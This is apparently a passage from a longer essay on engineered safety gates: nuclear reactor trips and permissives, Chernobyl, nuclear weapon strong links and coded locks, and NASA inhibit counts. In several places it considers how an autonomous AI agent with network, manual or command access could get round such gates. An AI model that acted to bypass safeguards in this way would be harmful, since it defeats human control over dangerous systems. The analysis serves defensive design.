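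Dropping the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds and leaves it in a passive safe state, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the earlier power. Cooling the fuel usually depends on equipment that has to keep running, so the protection system also starts emergency pumps and moves valves when it detects an accident.

### Starting up through the permissives

During a start-up, reactor power rises by many orders of magnitude. The protection system begins with low limits because a single limit near full power would allow a dangerously fast rise from a very low level. Operators block each low limit once a permissive confirms that the reactor has reached the next stage.

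Three sets of neutron detectors monitor the reactor as its power rises. The *source range* detectors work at the lowest power levels and trip the reactor at 100,000 counts per second. The *intermediate range* detectors trip it at about 25% of full power. The *power range* detectors have one trip at 25% and another at 109%.

| Condition as the plant starts up | Permissive | What changes | If the reading falls again |
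|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pressure passes 1,915 psi (132 bar) | P-11 | Any block on the low-pressure signal for emergency water injection ends automatically | Operators may block the signal for a planned cooldown |
| One of two intermediate range channels passes 10⁻¹⁰ amps | P-6 | Operators may block the source range trip | The trip returns automatically once both channels are below the limit |
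| Two of four power range channels pass 10% | P-10 | Operators may block both 25% trips | The trips return automatically once three channels are below 10% |
| Reactor or turbine power passes 10% | P-7 | Several trips, including those for low coolant pressure and low flow in two cooling loops, switch on automatically | They switch off once both are below 10% |
| Reactor power passes 39% | P-8 | Low flow in a single loop is enough to trip the reactor | Low flow in one loop no longer trips it |
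| Reactor power passes 50%, at some plants | P-9 | A turbine shutdown also trips the reactor | The reactor may keep running without the turbine |

If the operator forgets to block the 25% trips, the reactor shuts down, so it can't pass that level unless someone has deliberately allowed it. Blocking the trips is therefore a useful check on the operator's attention, although an operator who does it by habit may not have checked anything.

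The permissives also remove blocks automatically. If power falls below 10%, they restore the low trips, so no one has to remember to do it. A 1971 American standard already required this for any protection that operators could block. The reactor's bypass lasts only as long as the condition that justifies it, whereas Jefferson Lab's bypasses have a set removal date.

Operators can never block certain trips, including those at 109% power and 2,385 psi of coolant pressure and those for an abnormally fast rise or fall in power. A few interlocks protect equipment instead of the core. For example, blocking the source range trip removes the high voltage from its detectors. Above 10% power, another interlock prevents operators from switching the voltage back on, because the intense neutron radiation could damage the detectors.

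### Stopping withdrawal before a trip

Milder gates, called *rod stops*, prevent further withdrawal before the reactor reaches a trip limit. They leave the operator free to insert rods.

| Rod stop | Condition | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| C-1 | Either intermediate range channel reaches 20% power, unless operators have blocked the stop above 10% | All withdrawal |
| C-2 | Any of four power range channels passes 103% | All withdrawal |
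| C-3 and C-4 | Two of four channels come within 3% of a calculated heat limit | All withdrawal, and the turbine reduces its load |
| C-5 | Turbine power is below 15% | Automatic withdrawal only |
| C-11 | The last group of rods is almost fully out | Automatic withdrawal only |

One channel is enough to trigger the C-2 rod stop, whereas the reactor trip at 109% power needs two. This makes sense because a false rod stop does little harm, while a false trip shuts down the plant. Below 15% turbine power, a person can still withdraw rods, but the automatic controller can't.

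The limit behind C-3 changes with the state of the plant. It applies to the temperature rise of the water as it passes through the core, which indicates how much heat the core is producing. Leaving out a correction for timing, the trip limit is:

limit = ΔT₀ × [K₁ − K₂(T − T′) + K₃(P − P′) − f(ΔI)]

Here ΔT₀ is the temperature rise at full power, T is the average coolant temperature, P is the pressure, and T′ and P′ are their normal values. The Ks are adjustable constants. The last term depends on the difference in power between the top and bottom of the core. Hotter coolant, lower pressure and uneven power each bring the fuel closer to the point where steam blankets it and it overheats, so each lowers the limit.

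### Voting among channels

A channel is one sensor with its own power supply, wiring and electronics. Most trips need agreement between channels, so that one faulty sensor can neither shut down the plant nor prevent a shutdown. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to act when it should and a 1% chance of acting when it shouldn't, and that the channels fail independently.

With two-of-four voting, the system misses a needed trip only if at least three channels fail to act:

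4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

It trips falsely if at least two channels act falsely:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

| Channels needed for a trip | Missed refusal | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

One-of-two voting misses fewer trips than two-of-three voting but causes about 67 times as many false trips. Adding a fourth channel to two-of-three voting cuts missed trips by a factor of about 75 but doubles false trips.

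The fourth channel is also useful during testing and repairs. If technicians take one channel out of a two-of-three system and both remaining channels must then agree, the chance of a missed trip rises from 0.03% to 1.99%. A two-of-four system with one channel out still has two-of-three voting, so the chances of a missed trip and a false trip are each 0.03%.

Technicians can instead set the channel they are testing to its tripped state, so that a trip in any one of the remaining three shuts down the reactor. The chance of a missed trip is then 0.0001%, but the chance of a false one is nearly 3%. The source and intermediate range detectors have two channels each, and either channel can trip the reactor. Technicians therefore have to bypass the channel they are testing, which leaves one in service.

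### Separating protection from control

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sets the main American design rules for these systems in its standard 603. One rule separates protection from ordinary control. In a Westinghouse plant, according to another chapter of the NRC manual, the control system moves rods at varying speeds to keep the coolant at the right average temperature. The protection system drops the rods when something goes wrong, even if the control system caused it.

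The protection and control systems still share some sensors. An isolation amplifier copies a protection signal to the control system and prevents a short circuit or stray voltage on the control side from affecting the protection side. No signal that has passed through the amplifier returns to the protection equipment.

A sensor shared by the control and protection systems can cause an accident and also fail to detect it. If one channel reads too low, the controller may withdraw rods and raise power, while the faulty channel doesn't vote for a trip. Designers must assume that a second channel could fail at the same time. Four channels would still leave two good ones, enough for two-of-four voting to trip the reactor, but three would leave only one, and the reactor wouldn't trip.

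Computers make separation harder because one network can carry both measurements and commands. The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009) allows two-way communication between safety and ordinary equipment under strict conditions. Nothing from outside may inhibit or delay a safety function, even if the outside system is faulty or its software is corrupt. One processor handles messages, another performs the safety function, and the two exchange data only through shared memory. The safety processor must still finish its task on time if that memory is busy or fails.

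Under the guidance, a message also shouldn't be able to make the safety processor run a different part of its program. While the protection is in service, hardwired interlocks or a physical disconnection should prevent changes to its software. A workstation that can alter trip limits needs a cable that someone unplugs or a key switch that breaks the circuit, and disconnecting it through software is not acceptable. If the plant followed the guidance and people kept the keys, an agent with full control of the plant's ordinary computers couldn't switch off the protection through the network.

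### Completing a protective action and resolving conflicts

IEEE 603 also requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, after which an operator must deliberately return the system to normal. Without this rule, a trip could cancel itself, because the falling rods reduce reactor power and the measurement drops back below its limit. The logic might then restore electricity to the drive mechanisms with the rods only partly inserted.

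*FSAR Chapter 7*, from one American plant's safety report, describes a system that nobody can reset for 30 seconds after a trip, because the rods may still be descending. The system also commands the drive motors to run inwards, in case a stuck clutch has kept a rod from falling. An operator must then press a reset button before the reactor can start again. Blocking any command that would interrupt the rods makes the trip nearly all-or-nothing.

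Pumps and valves often serve both ordinary operation and emergencies, so they can receive contradictory commands. *Priority logic* determines which command reaches the actuator. For example, if the plant computer commands a valve to close because a tank is full, while the protection system commands it to open to cool the core, the priority logic passes on the command to open and blocks the computer's commands until the safety command ends. The logic has to be close to the valve, after the point where the two commands meet, and it works best if it is simple enough for engineers to test completely.

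A rule that safety commands come first works only if the actuator has one safe position. A valve that sends emergency water to a steam generator should be open if the generator is intact and the core needs cooling, but closed if the generator is leaking. Two safety systems might send the valve opposite commands, and the rule doesn't determine which one the valve should follow. The plant's designers have to rank the commands for each such valve. Control rods in a Westinghouse reactor are an easier case, since inserting them is the safe choice in nearly every situation.

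### Chernobyl and the limits of blaming the bypass

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. Soviet officials first blamed the accident almost entirely on the staff, who had allegedly broken rules and disabled protections. An international advisory group repeated much of this account in 1986, but revised it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7.

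| Protection | State during the test | Did the rules allow it? | Effect, according to INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Off for about 11 hours beforehand | Yes for the test, with the chief engineer's approval, but such a long period was unnecessary | None on the accident |
| Trip when both turbines stop | Blocked | Yes, and normal procedures required it at low power | A trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
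| Trip for low water level in the steam drums | Not reset as procedures required, but a trip at a lower level still worked | No, though the violation was technical | None on the accident |
| Minimum number of rods in the core | Below the limit for hours | No | Made the reactor unstable and the rods ineffective |

Operators could disable protections by connecting wires between accessible terminals. INSAG-7 criticises how lightly the plant treated such bypasses, but it doesn't conclude that any of the three disabled or altered trips and cooling systems in the table would have prevented the accident if left unchanged.

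The most important violation broke a limit that no gate enforced. The rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the core, but the protection system didn't measure it. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the figure, and it became unreliable around the time of the test. The operators probably didn't know the value. They also thought the limit helped them keep power even across the core, and didn't realise that it affected whether the reactor was stable.

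In this type of reactor, steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water it replaced, so more boiling could raise the power and cause still more boiling. Having few rods in the core strengthened this effect. The operators had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat but couldn't restore the power to that level, so they went ahead at 200.

The design of the rods made things worse. A section of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite was in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, and the power there rose. The absorbing part reached the bottom later, because full insertion took 18 seconds.

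A shutdown from that position could therefore briefly raise the power. INSAG-7 considers this effect probably decisive, though it isn't certain what started the surge. The report also suggests that cooling water close to boiling had made the reactor unstable. Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer rejects that part of the account in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rods' effect in 1983, and the chief design engineer had informed other plants and promised changes that never came. Many people apparently believed that the conditions necessary for it would not occur.

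Inserting control rods is usually safer than withdrawing them, but this did not hold at Chernobyl. A gate that moves a machine to a safe state whenever there is doubt works only if the movement itself is safe, so designers have to check that movement from every position the machine can reach. Adding more trips would not have fixed the problem at Chernobyl, because each trip would have inserted the rods in the same way.

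After the accident, engineers replaced the rods and cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds. They also installed 24 additional fast rods, designed to counteract a total loss of cooling water in under 2.5 seconds. New rules prohibited running the reactor steadily below 700 megawatts or bypassing its emergency protection at power, and a bypass now required two keys. Engineers also added a control-room display of the rod reserve, which operators had to maintain but previously could not see.

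### Costs in output, testing and time

A false trip at a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity loses 24,000 megawatt-hours for each day the plant stays shut. It also subjects the equipment to a sudden temperature change and makes the plant depend on cooling systems it might not otherwise have needed. Some trips are automatically blocked below 10% power, partly to avoid false trips.

The protection system's benefit is much larger. The manual cites risk estimates for two American plants, in which failures of the system contribute 6.3% of the risk of core damage at Surry and 1.3% at Sequoyah. If the system were certain to fail when needed, core damage would be 1,300 times as frequent at Surry and 450 times as frequent at Sequoyah.

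That reliability depends on regular testing, which requires bypasses. An older Westinghouse design had about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts, and testing the logic took four hours per train. To test one of the main breakers without dropping the rods, technicians close a bypass breaker in parallel with it. The train they are testing then no longer counts as working. If someone tries to close both bypass breakers at once, an interlock opens them, so a mistake can't bypass both trains.

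Testing the later electronic design takes about an hour per train. Its test pulses are too short to open the breaker, so the logic test needs no bypass breaker. Plants still have to wait for a shutdown to measure the system's response time, and they run the full emergency equipment during refuelling, every 14 to 24 months.

The rules also change slowly. American regulations still require the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 for reactors whose applications came after May 1999, and many older plants may follow its predecessors from 1968 or 1971. The NRC issued its current guidance on programmable devices in July 2023, incorporating the 2009 advice on communication. In a joint report quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the American, British and Canadian regulators call rapid AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical process. Slow change has an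 advantage for a gate that may have to work once in decades, because engineers accumulate evidence about a design only while it stays the same.

### AI and the control rods

In 2025 and 2026, American regulators discussed AI in nuclear plants mostly in general terms. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official said a review had found the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough" to adapt to AI, but said verifying explainability was harder. The agency's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* is mainly about its own use of the technology.

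Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* criticises the NRC for having no rules designed for AI and reports that four American reactors already use AI in live operation, though this can include many tasks other than moving control rods. A later opinion piece in Fierce Network describes NRC research into how to evaluate adaptive AI before it performs safety-critical tasks. These statements don't establish whether an AI system may move control rods.

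Existing guidance limits what could go inside the protection system. A draft of NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) calls for "predictable and repeatable" behaviour, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A neural network could meet this criterion, but only if it makes no random choices and does not keep learning during operation. Under the draft, the outputs should also follow from known relationships between the plant's state and the required response. This is harder to show for a large network, even one that never changes.

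An AI system in the ordinary control system would face fewer obstacles in principle. It could request rod movements while the rod stops and trips remained in separate equipment, much as the X-62A's safety monitors stayed outside the agent that flew it. But many other rules are written for human operators. Nuclear Engineering International reports on a study of gaps in the NRC's guides that considers AI operation up to full autonomy. The study lists manual actions as one category of gap and manual testing and monitoring as another. The second category affects more guides than any other.

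During start-up, the P-10 permissive lets an operator block the low trips at 10% power, on the assumption that someone has checked the instruments and decided to continue. If an agent blocked each trip as soon as the permissive allowed it, the reactor would still have its 109% limit, but the decision to continue at 10% would become automatic.

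## Nuclear weapons and the separation of authorisation from accident safety

Operators can restart a reactor after a false trip, but nobody can undo a nuclear explosion, and a single weapon can destroy a city. Detonation is therefore an extreme case of both irreversibility and physical reach. The safe state is simple, because a weapon needs no power, cooling or pilot to remain unexploded. But the armed forces also want the weapon to work at short notice, possibly during an attack.

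### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that an American weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never for any other reason. Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. He is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the overall safety of American weapon systems.

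Safety and reliability conflict because any switch that has to close before a weapon can fire may fail to close when it should. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to fit missile warheads with switches that would close only when they sensed the motion of a real flight. The Army objected that an extra switch would make the warheads less reliable. In 1959 the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's long-range bombers and missiles, wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety and fast, reliable weapons.

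Early bombs used a simpler gate, with crews keeping the nuclear material outside the bomb until shortly before use. Anyone could look and check whether the bomb was safe. But someone had to insert the material in flight, which was impossible in a missile. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the material inside the weapon, and switches replaced the physical separation.

Those switches had to deal with two different dangers, and American designers developed separate gates for each.

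| | Authorisation | Accident safety |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has someone with the authority ordered this? | Could an accident imitate the command? |
| Source of danger | A person who intends to use the weapon | Fire, impact or stray electricity |
| Gates | Permissive action links, two-person rule | Strong links, weak links, exclusion zones |
| Need for secrecy | The code must stay secret | The signal pattern can be public |

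### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell out. The crew had not armed either bomb, but the break-up pulled out the safety pins and started the arming sequence in both.

| Safeguard | Bomb whose parachute opened | Bomb that fell freely |
|---|---|---|
| Pins that only the crew should release | Came out | Came out |
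| Timer that delays arming after release | Ran to the end | Stopped early when the bomb hit the ground |
| Pressure switch that detects a fall | Closed | Partly closed |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | At "safe" on release, but the impact turned its indicator to "armed" |

Accounts agree that the arm/safe switch stopped the first bomb from detonating, but they differ on how to describe the other safeguards. In a 1969 memo, the Sandia supervisor Parker Jones concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) helped to publicise the memo. According to Weaver's summary of it, the bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the accident damaged or activated three. The engineers who examined the bombs in 1961 emphasised that the switch had worked as designed.

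Both descriptions are defensible. The pins failed, since they came out without the crew's command. The timer and the pressure switch did not malfunction, because the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling, and they had no way to detect whether anyone had intended that.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion. This fits Jones's concern that a short circuit could have turned the switch to "armed". Jones noted that crews had flown with other bombs in which shorted wires or human error had already turned the switch to that position.

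The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, concludes that the second bomb was not close to detonating. It calls the bomb virtually armed because the switch indicated "armed" when the recovery team dug it out, but the impact had also broken the switch's contacts, and the timer had not run long enough to start the main battery.

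### Signals that an accident can't imitate

Around 1968, Sandia's engineers began testing how weapon parts behaved in fires and crashes. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers concluded that they could not predict every accident, so they developed a design that relies on a few physical principles:

- An *exclusion zone* surrounds the parts that are essential for detonation with a barrier that keeps out electrical energy.
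- A *strong link* is a switch that controls the way through the barrier. It opens the path only when it receives a specific complex pattern of signals, which is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. If it receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position.
- A *weak link* is an essential part that fails early in an accident. In a fire, it stops working before the heat can breach the barrier or the strong link, and the weapon can no longer detonate.

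Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel around it does.

The arm/safe switch at Goldsboro responded to ordinary direct current, which a damaged aircraft could supply. A strong link needs a signal pattern that enters the weapon only when the crew deliberately arms it. The weapon does not store the pattern, so a short circuit cannot release a copy of it.

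The safety gates on nuclear weapons can be unusually drastic because, if one wrongly refuses a signal during an accident, the only loss is the weapon. By contrast, an airliner's designers could not let a spoiler lock itself permanently after one bad signal.

Strong links offer little protection against someone who knows the pattern and can send it. An autonomous agent with access to the manuals and the signal line would be in the same position, so only the authorisation gates would stop it. In 1961, William Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer, similarly worried that military manuals explained the weapons in too much detail. According to the National Security Archive (2022), he recommended giving them to fewer people and leaving out unnecessary details.

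The new design spread slowly. When Sandia's staff showed defence officials a board of burned and crushed components in the 1970s, some officials were angry because they saw it as a challenge to their management of the weapons. In 1990, only half of the American stockpile had the new safety features.

### One in a million, given the accident

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set numerical limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation:

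- In normal storage and operation, it must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon for each accident.

According to Wolfgang, the limits apply to any nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT. They cover component failures before the weapon receives its pre-arming signal, so they exclude the risk that someone sends that signal without permission.

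The National Security Archive instead describes the standard as an annual risk of at most one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The two versions are roughly compatible. If 10,000 weapons each last 30 years and just meet the limit for normal conditions, the risk for the whole arsenal is about one in 3 million per year. The risk from accidents also depends on how many weapons are in accidents each year.

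As with the standard for airliners, testing can't directly confirm such low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in a million trials, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Wolfgang notes that such testing would use up far more parts than the weapons would ever need.

The accident record provides even less evidence. The United States has acknowledged 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. If these were comparable trials of one design, they would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of detonation was below about 9% per accident. But they involved different designs, and some of the bombs did not have their nuclear material inside.

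Designers combine separate safety systems. Engineers can test for a failure rate of one in a thousand with about 3,000 trials, and two such systems in series have a one-in-a-million chance of both failing, unless a common cause such as a fire defeats both. (Spacecraft rules instead set the number of independent inhibits according to the severity of the hazard.) Tests and computer models can show whether a weak link fails before a strong link in a given fire, but they can't cover every possible accident.

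The one-in-a-million figure rests on physical reasoning, partial tests and an assumption of independence. For older weapons, analysts lacked even this kind of estimate. A review in the 1970s found that they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some accidents. Senior officials decided that further study and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred.

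### Codes and second persons

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that prevents people from arming or launching a weapon until they enter the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces held. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962):

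1. stopping a single mentally ill person from using a weapon
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner thought existing measures at least partly met the first aim. The fourth aim was the hardest to meet, because people who have captured a weapon have time to work around its lock. He wrote that fully meeting it would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

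The *two-person rule* requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or its controls. Sandia recommended it in 1961, along with coded locks. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers had to turn separate keys at the same time, and the keyholes were too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against one disloyal or unstable person, but two people working together can get around it. A coded lock stops them too if neither has the code.

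Military commanders resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Wiesner replied that the equipment was simple and would not make the weapons inherently less reliable. He acknowledged that the weapons would not work if the code did not arrive, which he called "a communication and management problem".

### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

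McNamara believed he had also had such locks installed on the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that SAC had installed the locks but set them all to 00000000. He wrote that his checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialled in any other digits, and that SAC worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorised launch.

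The military told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by quoting official documents. Under a 1973 manual, crews were to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. SAC's own history for 1977 describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with a launch order.

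The manual alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the eight zeros could have been a resting position instead of a code. The missing checklist step and the SAC history are stronger evidence. If Blair quotes them accurately, crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to enable their missiles, whether or not the zeros were a code. The lock would then have added almost nothing to the protection of the two-person rule.

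Blair's two accounts give different impressions of why this changed. In 2004 he described his campaign for working locks and then noted that SAC had activated them in 1977. In 2015 he explained that SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews and let one officer sleep during a shift. This weakened the two-person rule, so SAC introduced a real code to compensate.

### What another authorisation costs

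Each additional approval makes unauthorised use harder but adds another way for a valid order to fail. Suppose each approver independently has a 1% chance of wrongly agreeing to an unauthorised launch and a 5% chance of being unreachable when a valid order comes. Requiring two approvers instead of one would lower the chance that an unauthorised launch is approved from 1% to 0.01%, but raise the chance that a valid order fails because an approver is unreachable from 5% to 9.75%.

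| Approvals needed | Unauthorised launch goes ahead | Valid order is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two people | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| All of three people | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring approval from any two of three people makes both wrongful approval and failure to give a warranted approval less likely than relying on one person, much as voting does in a reactor. But more people must have the power to approve, and one convincing forgery could deceive all three, or one attack could cut them all off.

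The actual probability that an order will be blocked is unknown. The United States estimates how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out, but the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* points out that the calculation of weapon reliability excludes this estimate.

In the 1960s an attack on the people who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons was a serious possibility. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records Stern's 1961 warning that a few weapons could destroy the top command in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk before it gave the order to attack. Stern had found military officers unconcerned, because they expected aircraft commanders to realise that a war had begun and attack on their own initiative.

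A working coded lock prevents anyone without the code from using the weapon, even in an emergency. Wiesner's solution was to let commanders release the codes to the American officers guarding the weapons if circumstances demanded it. The weapons would then be as ready for use as they were without locks, but no better protected against those officers. Commanders might also have to decide very quickly when to release the codes. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* describes analyses in which high-altitude explosions paralysed communications and cut the warning of an attack to as little as seven minutes.

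## Spacecraft and the number of locks required by severity

NASA's safety rules for human spaceflight mostly set a minimum number of separate inhibits, or locks, against an unintended action, rather than a maximum probability that it will occur. The worse the harm the action could do, the more inhibits designers must include. A reviewer can count the inhibits on a circuit diagram before flight, but nobody can run enough tests to confirm a probability limit such as one in a million.

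### Two inhibits or three

NASA's *Safety Policy and Requirements For Payloads Using the Space Transportation System (STS)* (1980), which covers cargo on the Space Shuttle, requires two independent inhibits on a function that could cause a "critical" hazard and at least three on one that could cause a "catastrophic" hazard. The inhibits must stay in place while the hazard exists.

NASA's *SSP 51721*, the 2019 rules for equipment on the International Space Station, keeps the same numbers. It usually calls the locks "controls", a broader term that also covers other verifiable ways of preventing the event.

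| Class | Examples | What the design must survive | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Bruises, superficial burns, loss of a minor unit | No general rule | One, if the hazard is a release of hazardous material |
| Critical | An injury that needs a colleague's help or a doctor's advice, loss of a module that the station can do without | Any one failure or operator error | Two |
| Catastrophic | A disabling or fatal injury, loss of the station or of a crewed vehicle | Any two failures, any two errors, or one of each | Three |

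A hazard's severity class depends partly on whether the damage can be repaired. If the crew can restore a lost module through emergency repairs, the loss is critical. Damage that leaves the whole station unusable even after such repairs is catastrophic. Likelihood doesn't affect the class, so a designer can't drop an inhibit by arguing that the accident is improbable.

The boundaries between severity classes have moved. The Shuttle's 1980 rules classed any potential injury to a person as catastrophic, while the station's rules class non-disabling injuries as critical or lower. A robot arm that could gash an astronaut's hand would therefore have needed three inhibits on the Shuttle but needs only two controls on the station.

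Some parts, such as the wall of a pressure tank, can't sensibly have a backup. For these, NASA accepts "design for minimum risk", which relies on generous safety margins and careful verification instead of a required number of locks.

### What counts as a separate inhibit

Inhibits are independent only if no single credible failure, event or environment can remove more than one. If one timer releases three inhibits, NASA counts them as one, because a single fault in the timer would remove them all. Operators also may not send a block of commands that removes more than one inhibit.

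IAASS's *Commercial Human-Rated System Certification* (2018), a standard from an international space safety association, uses the same counts of two and three. It also calls for inhibits of different types where possible, such as one mechanical and one electrical.

For a catastrophic function, one of the three inhibits must break the return side of the circuit. If all three switches were on the supply side, a damaged live wire touching the circuit beyond them could still power the actuator. An open switch on the return side would prevent that current from completing the circuit.

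The 1980 rules also required one of the three inhibits to prevent operation by radio command. An agent with only radio access to the equipment therefore could not have operated it alone.

An inhibit can fail without anyone noticing, because the actuator stays still as long as another inhibit holds. NASA therefore generally requires monitoring of two of the three inhibits on a catastrophic function. If the accident would take more than 90 minutes to develop after an inhibit is lost, one check per orbit can be enough. Current from the monitoring circuit might defeat the inhibit, so designers have to limit that current. They also have to make the indicator change if the monitor fails.

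### A thruster and an arm beside the crew

A thruster that fires too close to a crewed spacecraft can heat it, contaminate it or push it off course. NASA required three mechanically independent valves in series between a payload's fuel and its liquid-fuelled engine. One valve had to isolate the tank, and at least one had to close automatically when its opening signal stopped. NASA also required at least three electrical inhibits to prevent the engine from firing.

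The station's rules require at least two valves, and a third if the thruster is on a main spacewalking route or burns a single propellant, which can release energy without mixing with anything else. The failure of one electrical inhibit must not open more than one valve.

These inhibits are necessary only near the crew, where ignition would be catastrophic. Under the 1980 rules, a payload with a solid rocket motor normally had to drift away from the Shuttle for at least 45 minutes, at 1 foot per second or faster, before ignition. If it moved straight away, it would then be at least 2,700 feet (about 820 metres) from the Shuttle.

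A folding arm in the Shuttle's cargo bay posed two opposite hazards. If it unfolded too early, it might break under the loads of landing or prevent a safe re-entry, so it needed three inhibits during launch and return. Once unfolded, it could stop the cargo bay doors from closing, and the Shuttle couldn't re-enter with them open. The payload therefore also needed a primary and a backup way to clear the doors, and together these had to tolerate two failures.

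NASA now uses "must-not-work" for functions that are hazardous if they operate inadvertently, and "must-work" for functions that are hazardous if they fail to operate. Locks help keep a must-not-work function from operating, but they make a must-work function less reliable, since any one lock can stick shut and block it.

Designers can cover moving equipment near spacewalkers, show that it is too slow or weak to hurt anyone, or fit it with inhibits. They may rely on a procedure, such as switching off the power when an astronaut approaches, only if a design solution isn't possible. NASA ranks procedures and training below design, automatic safety devices and alarms, partly because it is hard to verify whether a crew understands the purpose of a safeguard that depends on them.

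### Hazardous commands

Software usually removes inhibits on command, so the commands need gates too. NASA's *Hazardous Commands* defines two kinds of hazardous command. The first could lead to a critical or catastrophic hazard if software executed it by accident, out of sequence or incorrectly. The second could weaken the protection against such a hazard, for example by removing an inhibit or reducing the number of failures the system can survive.

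Under this definition, the command that removes the first of three inhibits is hazardous even though it moves nothing. If the definition did not cover removing an inhibit, an agent could remove two with ordinary commands and meet a strict check only at the third. The station's rules also classify as hazardous any command that controls a robot while it is supposed to be in its safe state, however small the movement.

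The software should handle a hazardous command as follows:

1. It checks the prerequisites, such as the correct mode and configuration, the proper sequence, and settings within the allowed range.
2. If a prerequisite isn't met, it rejects the command and alerts the crew, the ground operators or the program in charge.
3. If all are met, it executes the command and reports the result, or the reason for a failure.

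The software would refuse an agent's command to extend an arm by 2 metres if the arm was in maintenance mode, its latch was still closed, or its limit was 1.5 metres. The software should alert the agent to the refusal, because the agent might otherwise send its next command assuming the arm had moved. It should also be able to display the status of every software inhibit, each with its own identifier, so operators can see how much protection is left.

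Under NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements*, an operator must take at least two independent actions to override the software, such as confirming on a touchscreen and then pressing a physical button. This catches slips, such as a hand brushing the wrong control, but not mistaken beliefs, because an operator who has misread the situation will perform both actions. It would also do little to restrain a software agent, which can send two messages as easily as one, so the second action would have to come from a person or a separate system.

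The number of required actions can also rise as fewer backups remain. NASA's *Operator Action With Single System Failure* describes a spacecraft with two redundant sets of controls. One command is enough to disable the first set, once the software has checked that the second is available, but disabling the second takes two independent commands.

One of the station's data links may carry hazardous commands from the ground if the equipment authenticates the sender, protects the content and rejects replayed commands. But a single failure can cut that link, so NASA doesn't allow a must-work function to depend on it, and the crew needs another way to stop a dangerous action.

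### Three locks and one shared cause

Counting locks, or inhibits, works well only if they fail independently. If each of three locks fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are fully independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

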